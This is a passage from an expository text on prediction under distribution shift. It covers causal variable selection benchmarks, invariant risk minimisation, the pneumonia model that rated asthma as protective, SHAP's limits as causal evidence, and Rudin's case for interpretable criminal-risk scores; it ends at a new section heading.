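The data come mostly from surveys, hospital records and government statistics. Each task is to predict which of two outcomes is true, such as whether a person's income is high or low. Each data set covers several populations, called domains. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some of these and held out the rest. In-domain accuracy is the share of correct predictions on new cases from the training populations, and out-of-domain accuracy is the same measure for the held-out populations.

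For each task, the researchers sorted the variables with help from published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They counted a variable as causal if it almost certainly affects the outcome and the outcome is unlikely to affect it. A wider set, called "arguably causal", adds variables that affect the outcome but may also result from it, and variables whose effect is plausible but uncertain. Five of the tasks illustrate the sizes of these sets.

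| Task | Population kept back | All variables | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or low income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting for president | The South | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| High blood pressure | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 |
| Death in hospital after intensive care admission | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

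The strict set can be very small. For income, it contains age, sex, race and place of birth. It leaves out education, occupation and working hours, which are only arguably causal because people with money can pay for college and choose how much to work. For deaths in hospital, it contains age, sex, ethnicity, height and weight, but omits every vital sign, though any hospital forecasting deaths would use them. Nastl and Hardt accept that their strict rule may exclude real causes, so they also built the wider set. They describe both sets as approximations to the true causal parents.

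### What a causes-only predictor costs

Nastl and Hardt trained the same learners on each set of variables. These included neural networks, methods designed for distribution shift, and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They tried 50 settings of each learner and chose among them by accuracy on the training populations, so the held-out population did not influence the choice. They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison and another 468,000 for the checks.

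In all 16 tasks, the models that used all the variables had the highest accuracy both in-domain and out-of-domain, within the margin of error. The arguably causal set did at least as well as the strict set in every task. In seven tasks, the strict set contained so little information that its best models predicted the more common answer for nearly everyone.

Models limited to causal or arguably causal variables were also generally no better at keeping their accuracy when the population changed. In seven tasks, the models with all the variables lost significantly less accuracy than those with the strict set. The strict set lost less only for deaths in hospital, because its model predicted the same answer for everyone. In 15 tasks, the losses for the arguably causal set and for all variables were too similar to tell apart.

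In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on some of the same tasks, and their averages show how much accuracy is lost. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions from XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Variables used | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 81.24 | 69.92 | 11.32 |
| Arguably causal | 84.84 | 76.72 | 8.12 |
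| All | 85.22 | 77.00 | 8.22 |

Using only the strict set lowers performance by 4 percentage points in the familiar populations and by 7 in the new ones, where causal variables should have helped. These figures are rough because Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings of the program instead of tuning it. The averages can also hide large differences between tasks.

Adding the arguably causal variables recovers 6.8 of the 7.1 points lost out-of-domain. Variables with no plausible effect on the outcome contribute only the last 0.3 points. With an ordinary neural network, they slightly reduce out-of-domain accuracy, from 73.84% to 73.29%. Most of the loss therefore comes from requiring near-certainty that a variable is a cause. Accepting any plausible cause loses very little accuracy, although in some tasks it excludes almost no variables. For predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction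 to infection, the arguably causal set contains 39 of the 40 variables.

Five tasks also include variables that the outcome almost certainly affects. For example, the unemployment task includes the number of weeks a person worked in the past year. Used alone, these variables predicted no better in-domain than giving everyone the same answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly out-of-domain. Yet Nastl and Hardt found that adding them to the causal variables improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five tasks. This makes sense in the unemployment task, because someone who is out of work has usually worked fewer weeks, with or without a high school diploma.

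### Could the variables have been sorted wrongly?

To check whether their results depended on a few mistaken judgements about what causes what, Nastl and Hardt removed the causal variables one at a time, and added variables one at a time to the arguably causal set. They also drew 500 random sets of variables for each of 14 tasks, leaving out the two intensive-care tasks with thousands of variables. Almost none of these sets predicted better out-of-domain than the full set of variables.

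The exceptions all occurred in one task, predicting whether a pupil will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Every set of variables that did better than the full set lacked the variable for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That variable is one of the clearest causes in the study, since some skills are harder than others. But the mix of skills differs greatly between the training schools and the new ones. A likely explanation is that the models had seen too few examples of some skills to learn how hard they are. The worst-case theorem does not account for this difficulty because it assumes that the builder knows exactly how the outcome depends on its causes.

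Nastl and Hardt removed non-causal variables one at a time. Accuracy in the new population fell without marital status in the income task and without state of residence in the blood pressure task. They suggest that both variables carry information about people's social and economic circumstances, which the data only partly record. This would make them proxies, like the blood marker that stood in for unmeasured severity.

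Causal discovery algorithms infer the arrows of a causal model from data instead of relying on human judgement, but they seldom gave a usable answer. The PC algorithm, which uses patterns of statistical independence, found any causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. For diabetes it found high blood pressure, which medical researchers consider a consequence. Another algorithm needed so much memory that Nastl and Hardt could run it on only 1,000 records, and the only cause of unemployment it found was being born in South Dakota. No set of variables selected by PC or two related algorithms predicted better than the arguably causal variables.

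### Invariant risk minimisation and the coloured digits

Choosing variables is impractical when the inputs are images, because no single pixel is a cause of anything. Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 for such cases. Instead of selecting variables, the method learns a function φ that turns the raw input into a few features, and a final classifier w that turns those features into a probability. If R_e is the error in training environment e, IRM aims to

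minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘φ), where w must be the best classifier for φ in every environment at once

If a feature's relationship with the outcome changes between environments, the best w changes too, so the condition excludes that feature. The exact condition is hard to compute, so the program adds a penalty for violating it, and the user has to choose its strength.

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, but they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so a model that classified every digit correctly by shape would agree with the labels 75% of the time. They then coloured the digits so that colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test images.

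Ordinary training pools the two environments and minimises the average error. The resulting model relies on colour, which predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Colour fails the IRM condition because it predicts the label with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, and no single w can match both. Shape meets the condition because its probability is 0.75 in both. A method that fully meets the condition is therefore 10 points less accurate than ordinary training on the training data, but 65 points more accurate in the test.

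The advantage mostly disappeared on data not designed for the purpose. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared IRM and many other methods on image benchmarks for domain generalisation, which means predicting in a population absent from training. According to Nastl and Hardt, no method systematically beat ordinary training, and a later benchmark of tabular data gave a similar result. Nastl and Hardt tried IRM and four related methods on the eight tasks that had enough training populations. None improved on standard learners that used the arguably causal variables. The methods may have found features similar to those Nastl and Hardt picked by hand, or they may have predicted poorly.

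Reddy and colleagues report worse averages for IRM. With all the variables, its out-of-domain accuracy was 64.89%, compared with 73.29% for an ordinary neural network. The gap probably exaggerates IRM's weakness, since they used random settings and its performance depends on the strength of its penalty.

### Correlations that did not break

The misleading correlation reverses in the coloured digits, but Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues argued in 2025 that the shifts in many benchmarks do not reverse such correlations. In Zuo and Wang's summary, these benchmarks favour ordinary training because the correlations it relies on still hold in the test population. If so, the 16 tasks show that causal variables are unnecessary under mild shifts, but not whether they are needed under severe ones.

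Nastl and Hardt largely agree with this reading. They say their results do not contradict the theory but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in data of this kind. In their simulations, the causal predictor also became the best only after a strong shift. They also describe a simple case in which ordinary training is bound to carry over. Suppose two populations contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people of the same kind have the same chance of the outcome in both. The best possible classifier for one population is then also the best for the other, and boosted trees come close to it when there are many records and few variables.

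But some of the new populations were less similar to the old ones. In the averages above, even the best predictor lost 8 points, and in two tasks the effects of the outcome were very misleading on their own, so some relationships must have changed. The full set of variables still predicted best, presumably because enough of the other relationships held. Apparently, none of the shifts was strong enough to make leaving out the non-causal variables worthwhile.

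Stronger shifts do occur in practice. Nastl and Hardt cite a study by Bret Nestor and colleagues, who trained models on intensive-care records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. When the hospital changed its clinical information system in 2008, the way it recorded measurements changed, and models trained on the raw records became much less accurate, as happened with the cheaper analyser in the worked example. Accuracy held up much better when the researchers first grouped different measurements of the same bodily quantity. To do this, they had to know how the records were produced, but they did not have to restrict the models to causes of death.

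Nastl and Hardt conclude that advocates of causal methods should produce real data sets on which those methods perform better. That is a reasonable demand on researchers, but a hospital or lender has a harder problem, because benchmark results help it only if its next change of population resembles those in the benchmark. A later section examines chest X-ray classifiers that recognise which hospital took the image. They passed the usual tests before anyone tried them at other hospitals.

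### Causes that nobody measured

Even a severe shift would not give the causal predictor an advantage if it changed a cause missing from the data. Reddy and colleagues think this explains the results on the 16 tasks. They focus on hidden confounders, which are unmeasured variables that affect both the inputs and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policy influences both what households earn and whether they receive food stamps. If policy differs between states, the relationship between household income and food stamps will differ too, even if households respond to policy in the same way everywhere.

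Reddy and colleagues simulated several populations, and within each one the outcome rises with the input. A hidden confounder is higher in some populations than in others, which makes the outcome fall with the input in the pooled data. Ordinary regression on the input learned the wrong direction, and so did IRM. Adding summary statistics for each population, such as its average input, let the regression recover the right direction, and adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further. They conclude that a predictor should learn what is particular to each population instead of discarding it.

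Nastl and Hardt applied invariant causal prediction, an algorithm that searches for stable sets of variables, to six tasks. In four of them, including income and food stamps, it rejected every possible set. Shifting hidden causes would produce this result, as they did in the two-equation example when average severity changed. However, a statistical test on a very large sample can also reject a set because of differences too small to affect predictions.

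The measurements that Reddy and colleagues offer as direct evidence are unreliable. They estimate how much the relationship between inputs and outcome differs between populations by the conditional mutual information I(Y; E | X). This is the amount that knowing the population E adds to what the inputs X already reveal about the outcome Y. The quantity has an upper limit:

I(Y; E | X) ≤ H(Y) ≤ 1 bit

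H(Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know anything about the case. It is at most one bit for a question with two answers, but the reported values for seven of the eight data sets are between 1.88 and 2.13. The estimation must have gone wrong, so we can't use these figures to judge how large the differences are.

The mechanism itself may differ from place to place, so even accurate measurements would not show that hidden confounders were responsible for the results. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists expect such differences. Smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less so in California. States also set their own eligibility rules for food stamps, so the same household may qualify in one state and not in another. Someone building a model could correct for a hidden confounder by measuring it, but correcting for a different mechanism requires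 outcomes from the new place or knowledge of its rules.

Two applications by Zuo and Wang indicate roughly how much a predictor gains by adapting to each population. The first predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, apparent temperature, humidity and wind speed, and treats each of 730 days as a separate environment. The second predicts the logarithm of income from census records and treats each state as an environment. The table shows the mean squared errors on days or states left out of training.

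| Method | Bicycle rentals | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, all variables | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| Choosing variables for each environment | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Adjusting every weight to each environment | 30.37 | 0.6134 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | not run |

Choosing variables reduces the error by 3.7% for bicycle rentals and 0.4% for income, while adjusting every weight reduces it by 13% and 0.5%, respectively. The income gains are small compared with the variation between groups of states. Invariant causal prediction again found no stable set of variables, so it predicted the same average for every hour, and its error was 35% higher than that of least squares. For bicycle rentals, anchor regression did no better than least squares because the tuning always set its penalty to γ = 1, where the two methods are the same.

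Adaptation can also increase error. In a variant of the income study that described each state by fixed summary statistics, the method that adjusts every weight had an error of 24.11 for Alaska, compared with 0.78 for least squares. Alaska's statistics lay far outside the range of the training states, and the method extrapolated.

These applications support Zuo and Wang's explanation of the 16 tasks only indirectly. Their baseline is least squares on all the variables, so the gains measure the benefit of adapting, not the advantage of proxies over a causes-only model. All four inputs in the bicycle study describe the weather, which plausibly affects whether people cycle, so the study hardly tests non-causal variables. The best evidence that proxies help in real data is still that accuracy fell when Nastl and Hardt removed variables such as marital status.

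### What the true causal graph would add

Causal discovery did so poorly on the real tasks that it is unclear from them how much a builder would gain from knowing the true graph. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, answered this question with 3,450 simulated tables, for which they knew the graph because they had generated the data from it. The Markov boundary of an outcome consists of its causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. Under standard assumptions, it is the smallest set of variables that contains all the information the rest of the table has about the outcome.

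A builder with unlimited data would gain nothing from the boundary, since the full table contains the same information. With limited data, each unnecessary variable adds a weight to estimate. For least squares with n records, p variables and noise of variance σ², Wan and colleagues give the expected extra error as

σ² · p / (n − p − 1)

With σ² = 1 and 1,000 records, 20 variables add 0.02 to the error, and 400 add 0.67. The size of this effect depends on the learner. Restricting the inputs to the true boundary reduced the median error by 35% for ridge regression, a form of least squares that shrinks the weights but keeps every variable, and by 4% for XGBoost, which already largely ignores useless variables.

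The formula helps explain why Nastl and Hardt saw no benefit from smaller sets. Their income task has roughly a million training records and only 23 variables, so including a useless variable barely reduces accuracy. The boundary also includes effects of the outcome, so Wan and colleagues found a use for the causal graph but not for a model restricted to causes. They drew their training and test data from the same population, so they measured accuracy but did not test it under shifts.

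The advantage mostly vanished when an algorithm had to find the boundary. The true boundary helped most in larger tables, but one method failed to finish any table with 100 variables in the time allowed, and the other two reached their limit at about 200. The algorithms also often left out variables that belonged in the boundary. At 200 variables, one of them found fewer than half of these. For every learner tested, leaving out a variable that belonged did more harm than adding a useless one, because more data can reduce the error from an extra weight but cannot replace missing information.

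Two of the learners that Wan and colleagues tested, TabPFN and TabICL, were trained on artificial tables simulated largely from causal models. Both are tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained once and then applied to new tables without further fitting. To simulate a table from a causal model, the developers draw a random causal graph, assign an equation to each variable and generate records. They make millions of tables, hide the outcome in some records of each, and train the network to predict it from the other records. A user then gives the network a real table with known outcomes, together with new cases, and it predicts the outcomes of the new cases.

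Causal models are used here to generate realistic training data. The simulated tables contain common causes, chains of influence and irrelevant columns, much as real tables do. But the network is trained to predict one column from the observed values of the others, so it learns to use any informative column, whether or not it is a cause. It does not return a causal graph, and it would forecast rain from the household barometer even if someone had moved the needle by hand.

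This training also doesn't teach the networks to ignore irrelevant columns completely. Wan and colleagues found that using the true boundary reduced the median error by 12% for TabPFN and 18% for TabICL. Boundaries estimated by an algorithm usually made TabPFN worse.

A developer could use the same simulator to train a network on interventions, since the equations determine what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. But different causal models can fit the observations in a real table equally well, as Loftus described, so the network's answer would depend on which graphs the developer chose to simulate most often.

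## Pneumonia risk: a model that rated asthma as protective

In the 16 tasks above, nobody acted on the predictions, so a model could safely use any correlation that lasted. Hospitals act on risk scores, which can change the outcomes the scores predict. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Doctors could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is much cheaper and usually more comfortable. One of the models predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma.

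### How much better was the neural network?

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Medical experts chose 46 variables, including age, asthma, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. The researchers built the models from 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The methods included logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learns if–then rules. Two of the eight were causal discovery algorithms, but the researchers used them only to find good predictors.

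*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) showed that overall accuracy was a poor guide for this purpose with the rule learner. The most accurate set of rules classified 90% of patients correctly, but it put 99% of all patients in the low-risk group, including 422 of the 451 who died. When the researchers counted a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm, the program selected rules that put 35% of patients in the low-risk group. The death rate in that group was 1%, which met the clinicians' target, although overall accuracy fell to 45%.

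Cooper and colleagues therefore counted the deaths among the patients each model rated safest. Fewer than 1.5% of the safest 30% died, whichever model was used. In groups ranging from the safest 10% to the safest 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other, so the network had no clear advantage by this measure.

The network did better in a second study. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used data from 2,287 patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of whom had been treated at home. A "dire outcome" meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. The table gives each model's AUC on 686 test patients. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a dire outcome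 above a random patient without one.

| Model | 1,200 training patients | 1,601 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Standard neural network | 0.848 | 0.854 |
| Learned rules | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.774 |

The gap between the network's 0.86 and logistic regression's 0.77, which later accounts quote, probably overstates what the network added. Logistic regression did worse when trained on more patients, and the researchers suspected that their method of selecting its variables was the cause. With 1,200 training patients, the gap was 0.04. The 35 learned rules came within about 0.01 of the best network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

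### The asthma rule and the decision against the network

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the data sets led the rule learner to produce a rule that assigned pneumonia patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project, but he and his co-authors were writing about two decades later, and neither of the 1990s papers described above includes the rule.

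In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than average because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked well. Without hospital treatment, their risk is much higher than average. If hospitals had used the model's score to send low-risk patients home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern from the same records. They knew of ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients or removing the asthma variable. But they decided against using the networks in a clinical trial because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually aggressive treatment, and a network's predictions might then lead doctors to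 send them home.

They went ahead with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the mistake was in a single weight, which anyone could find and change. Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997), in *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, used the 14,199 records to derive a simple rule that sorts patients into five risk classes.

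Learned rules are not always easy to read, either. The rule sets in the 1997 comparison contained between 90 and 427 rules, and when rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program added up their strengths. Someone could check each rule for a suspicious claim about asthma, but would have struggled to work out by hand how the whole set would rate a patient.

### A sum of readable curves

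Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. A generalised additive model gives each variable its own curve and adds up the values. Their version also includes some pairs of variables:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here p is the probability of death, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. β₀ sets the average risk, f_j is the curve for variable j, and f_jk is a surface for variables j and k, which a doctor can view as a coloured map. In logistic regression, every f_j is a straight line and there are usually no f_jk terms.

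The program builds each variable's curve from many small decision trees that use only that variable. It then looks for pairs of variables that explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the model has 56 terms.

The model makes a prediction by adding up terms. The average risk of about 10% corresponds to a score of −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other term is zero, the total is at least −0.85, which means a risk of death of at least 30%. Without the fever, the total would be −1.85, or 14%.

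The same study included a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The training data for this task covered about 196,000 patients and 3,956 variables. The table gives the AUC for both tasks.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
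| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Using the readable model therefore sacrificed almost no accuracy on either task; a later section considers how far this holds for other data sets. The table omits the 1990s networks, but Caruana and colleagues put the networks' AUC about 0.02 above logistic regression's on the pneumonia data. That would make it about 0.86, the same as the additive model's. A conference abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, likewise describes the additive model as equal to the best of those networks.

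### What the curves showed, and how to edit them

The additive model also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone changes the model's curves.

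Other curves reflected how hospitals had recorded the data. The heart-rate curve was almost flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. The database records both normal and missing measurements as zero, which was the value for 91% of patients. Risk was lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors seldom order it for people who look well. A missing result is a useful proxy for a doctor's impression, but it would stop being one if a hospital began testing everyone.

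A clinician can edit the model by flattening the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The program centres every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, so removing a curve doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall. Removing the asthma variable before fitting would be a worse repair. Caruana and colleagues warn that refitting the model with different variables changes the remaining curves, so the curve for wheezing, for example, might absorb part of the asthma pattern.

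Flattening the curve stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but it doesn't show how much asthma raises the risk for someone treated at home. Every patient in the data was in hospital, so a clinician who redraws the curve has to get that number from another source.

Because the model was readable, a person could see the asthma term and change it. But recognising the term as dangerous required knowing that asthma is a serious complication and that hospitals had treated asthma patients differently. A reader without that knowledge might have accepted the lower risk as a medical discovery. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, which makes it much harder to inspect than the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues explain it by showing, for each of three patients, the six terms that add most to the patient's risk. Such a list would omit a term that wrongly lowers a patient's risk,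 as the asthma term did.

### Risk under past care and risk under a chosen treatment

The pneumonia models estimate how often patients with findings x died under the care that doctors chose for them. If T is the type of care, this is an average over past choices:

P(death | x) = Σ_t P(T = t | x) × P(death | x, T = t)

A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to compare two different quantities:

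P(death | x, do(T = home)) and P(death | x, do(T = hospital))

As with the barometer, "do" means that someone sets the value from outside. An invented example shows how much the two kinds of risk can differ. Two groups of hospital patients differ only in whether they have asthma, and no other factor that affects survival influenced who went to intensive care.

| Group | Share in intensive care | Risk in intensive care | Risk on an ordinary ward | Observed risk |
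|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 25% | 7.0% |
| No asthma | 10% | 4% | 12% | 11.2% |

Asthma raises the risk of death under either type of care, but the observed risk is lower for patients with asthma because most of them received the better care. Neither the table nor the 1990s data includes a column for treatment at home.

The observed risks are correct forecasts for a hospital that keeps treating patients as before. Testing the model on held-out patients would confirm them, because the same doctors treated those patients. A corrected score that rated asthma patients by their 25% risk on an ordinary ward would look less accurate in the same test. Caruana and colleagues report no AUC for an edited model, but a lower AUC would not have shown that the edit was wrong.

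To estimate risk under a chosen treatment from hospital records, researchers need to know which treatment each patient received and to have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. The records must also include similar patients who received each treatment. The first pneumonia data set did not meet this last requirement because it contained no patients treated at home.

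In the 1997 paper, the original researchers state that they assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They considered a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but judged it unethical because some severely ill people would be treated at home. Instead, they planned to use the second data set to predict outcomes separately for each place of treatment.

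The 2005 paper does not carry out that plan. The best network used the place of treatment only as an extra outcome to predict during training, along with others such as length of stay and cost. The researchers had found that learning related outcomes helps a network predict the main one. Learning to predict the place of treatment could teach the network which patients doctors tend to admit, but not how the same patient would fare in each place.

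To estimate the benefit of using the network, Cooper and colleagues assumed that hospitalized patients whom it would send home would have had the same outcomes at home. At the threshold they chose, the network would have sent 394 of the 686 test patients home, five of whom had a dire outcome (1.3%). Doctors had treated 280 at home, and five of those had a dire outcome (1.8%). The network therefore seemed to allow more home treatment at no extra risk. Applying the reduction in admissions to emergency departments across the United States would save about $1.5 billion a year in 1994 dollars.

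But 132 of those 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have fared at home. The paper's figures imply that three of the five dire outcomes occurred among these 132. If home treatment had doubled that to six, the rate for the whole group would have been 8 in 394, or 2.0%, slightly worse than the doctors' record. The numbers are too small to establish that this would have happened, but the comparison with the doctors depends heavily on the assumption that these patients would have done as well at home.

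Cooper and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and say that only an experiment could establish the benefit. They cite a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving doctors a model's predictions of death reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. Such a trial leaves the final decision to doctors, so it avoids the ethical problem of sending patients home at random. It also measures the effects of using a score in practice, which AUC does not measure.

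### When a harmful score looks more accurate

If a hospital had used the asthma rule to send patients home, the extra deaths would have contradicted the score. In other cases, acting on a score makes it look more accurate.

Suppose that half of a hospital's pneumonia patients are frail. With intensive care, 40% of the frail patients and 10% of the others die. Without it, 60% and 15% would die. At first everyone receives intensive care, so a score that predicts risks of 40% and 10% exactly matches each group's death rate, and its AUC is 0.70. The hospital then decides to withhold intensive care from anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, because it believes these patients will probably die anyway.

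| | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among frail patients | 40% | 60% |
| Deaths among other patients | 10% | 10% |
| Deaths overall | 25% | 35% |
| AUC of the score | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The policy kills one patient in ten who would otherwise have lived, yet the score's AUC rises because frailty now more sharply separates those who die from those who survive. After the change, the predicted risk of 40% is too low for frail patients. Refitting the model would correct the prediction to 60%, which would seem to justify the policy even more strongly.

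Researchers in medical machine learning still disagree about how to test predictions of what a treatment would do. Adibi, Cao and colleagues (2025) report in *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* on a 2024 symposium where participants noted that no standard benchmark exists because the true effect of a treatment is rarely known. Some suggested estimating effects from ordinary records and checking the estimates against randomised trials. Others wanted to judge a method by how good the resulting decisions are.

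Participants also said that the most accurate predictors often need non-causal correlations, as the 16 tasks suggest. That applies to forecasts of what will happen if care continues as before. But for a doctor choosing a treatment, a more accurate forecast of this kind does not make up for a wrong answer about the treatment.

### Why SHAP values are not evidence about causes

Developers who use an opaque model often try to recover the missing reasons with a post-hoc explanation. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, divides a prediction among the inputs:

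f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p

φ₀ is the average prediction, and φ_j is the amount that SHAP credits to input j for this particular case. The result resembles a prediction from the additive model, except that SHAP calculates the terms afterwards and a doctor cannot repair the original model by editing them. Applied to the 1990s network, SHAP might well have exposed the asthma pattern. But it would have described what the network did with asthma, not what asthma does to patients.

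The same is true of the blood marker X in the earlier example. The usual form of SHAP would assign it 0.5·X, its term in the best predictor, although the marker has no effect on recovery.

SHAP's own documentation includes a warning about this, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. In it, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers whose subscriptions were due for renewal. They trained XGBoost to predict who would renew, then compared the SHAP values with the true effects, which they knew from the simulation.

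| Input | Pattern in the SHAP values | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Slightly more renewals |
| Advertising spend | More spending, more renewals | None |
| State of the economy | Better economy, more renewals | More renewals |

Customers who need the product use it more, encounter more bugs and are more likely to report them. They are also more likely to renew. The data do not record need, so the model uses bug reports as a proxy. Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem likely to leave, which makes discounts look harmful. Intensive care could look harmful for the same reason in a hospital that reserves it for the sickest patients.

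These patterns cause no trouble for an accountant who wants to forecast revenue, but they mislead a manager who wants to increase renewals. Few managers would respond by adding bugs to the product, but many would believe that advertising works, so the error about advertising is more likely to cost the company money.

The model gets the economy right because, in the simulation, the economy is unrelated to the other inputs and to customers' need. For advertising, the company has the data to correct the error. It spends more on customers who use the product often or whose product was recently upgraded, and it records both facts. Dillon and colleagues used a method called double machine learning, which works as follows:

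1. Predict advertising spend from the other recorded variables.
2. Predict renewal from the same variables.
3. Test whether the part of advertising spend that the first model failed to predict is related to the part of renewal that the second failed to predict.

They found no evidence that advertising had an effect (p = 0.85), which is correct. This method also requires causal knowledge, because the analyst has to decide which variables to adjust for. Sales calls, for example, increase renewals partly by leading to other interactions with the customer. Adjusting for those interactions would hide part of the benefit of the calls.

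The same method still estimated a large negative effect for discounts, because it cannot adjust for an unmeasured need. Dillon and colleagues recommend an experiment, or some other source of randomness in who gets a discount, unless the company can measure need or find a good proxy for it.

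## Criminal-risk and credit scores: the accuracy price of a readable model, and the law

On the pneumonia data, a readable additive model was as accurate as a neural network. If that result were typical, lawmakers could require readable models for important decisions with almost no loss of accuracy. Risk scores for defendants and borrowers are a good test of whether it is typical. American judges consult these scores on bail and parole, lenders use them to decide on loans, and researchers have tried simple and complex models on the same records.

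### Why explanations of opaque models can mislead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who has built models for courts, hospitals and electricity companies, reports in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that she has not yet found a high-stakes task that needs an opaque model. She wants developers to use transparent models instead of attaching post-hoc explanations to opaque ones.

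The explanations she means are simpler models that imitate the original. Such a model cannot imitate the original perfectly, because if it did, the developer could use it instead of the original. If the two agree on 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person who receives it cannot tell. Even an explanation that always gives the same answer as the original may use different inputs.

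Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In 2016, ProPublica reporters fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. They found that race helped to predict the scores even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Its formula seems to be nonlinear, and a linear model may describe the effects of age and criminal history too crudely. Since both are correlated with race, including race could then improve the linear model's predictions even if COMPAS doesn't use it.

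Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced a classifier. For one photograph of a dog, the map explaining the label "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map explaining "transverse flute".

These arguments apply more strongly to some kinds of explanation than to others. A lender can tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt, then check the claim by running the model again. Such a counterfactual explanation can be exactly true even of an opaque model. Rudin objects that it doesn't help anyone combine the score with facts that the model ignores. A published formula for COMPAS, for instance, would show judges that it ignores how serious the current crime is. They have to weigh that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing.

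She also worries about mistakes in data entry. A COMPAS questionnaire covers more than 130 items. If clerks get 1% of them wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The company that sells COMPAS has answered that its risk score uses only six inputs and that the other items assess a defendant's needs. With six items the chance would be about 6%, though some of those inputs may combine several answers. Outsiders cannot check this because the formula is secret.

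The term "black box" covers two separate problems, secrecy and complexity. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without any standard learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could understand the formula if the company published it.

### Why an accurate simple model probably exists

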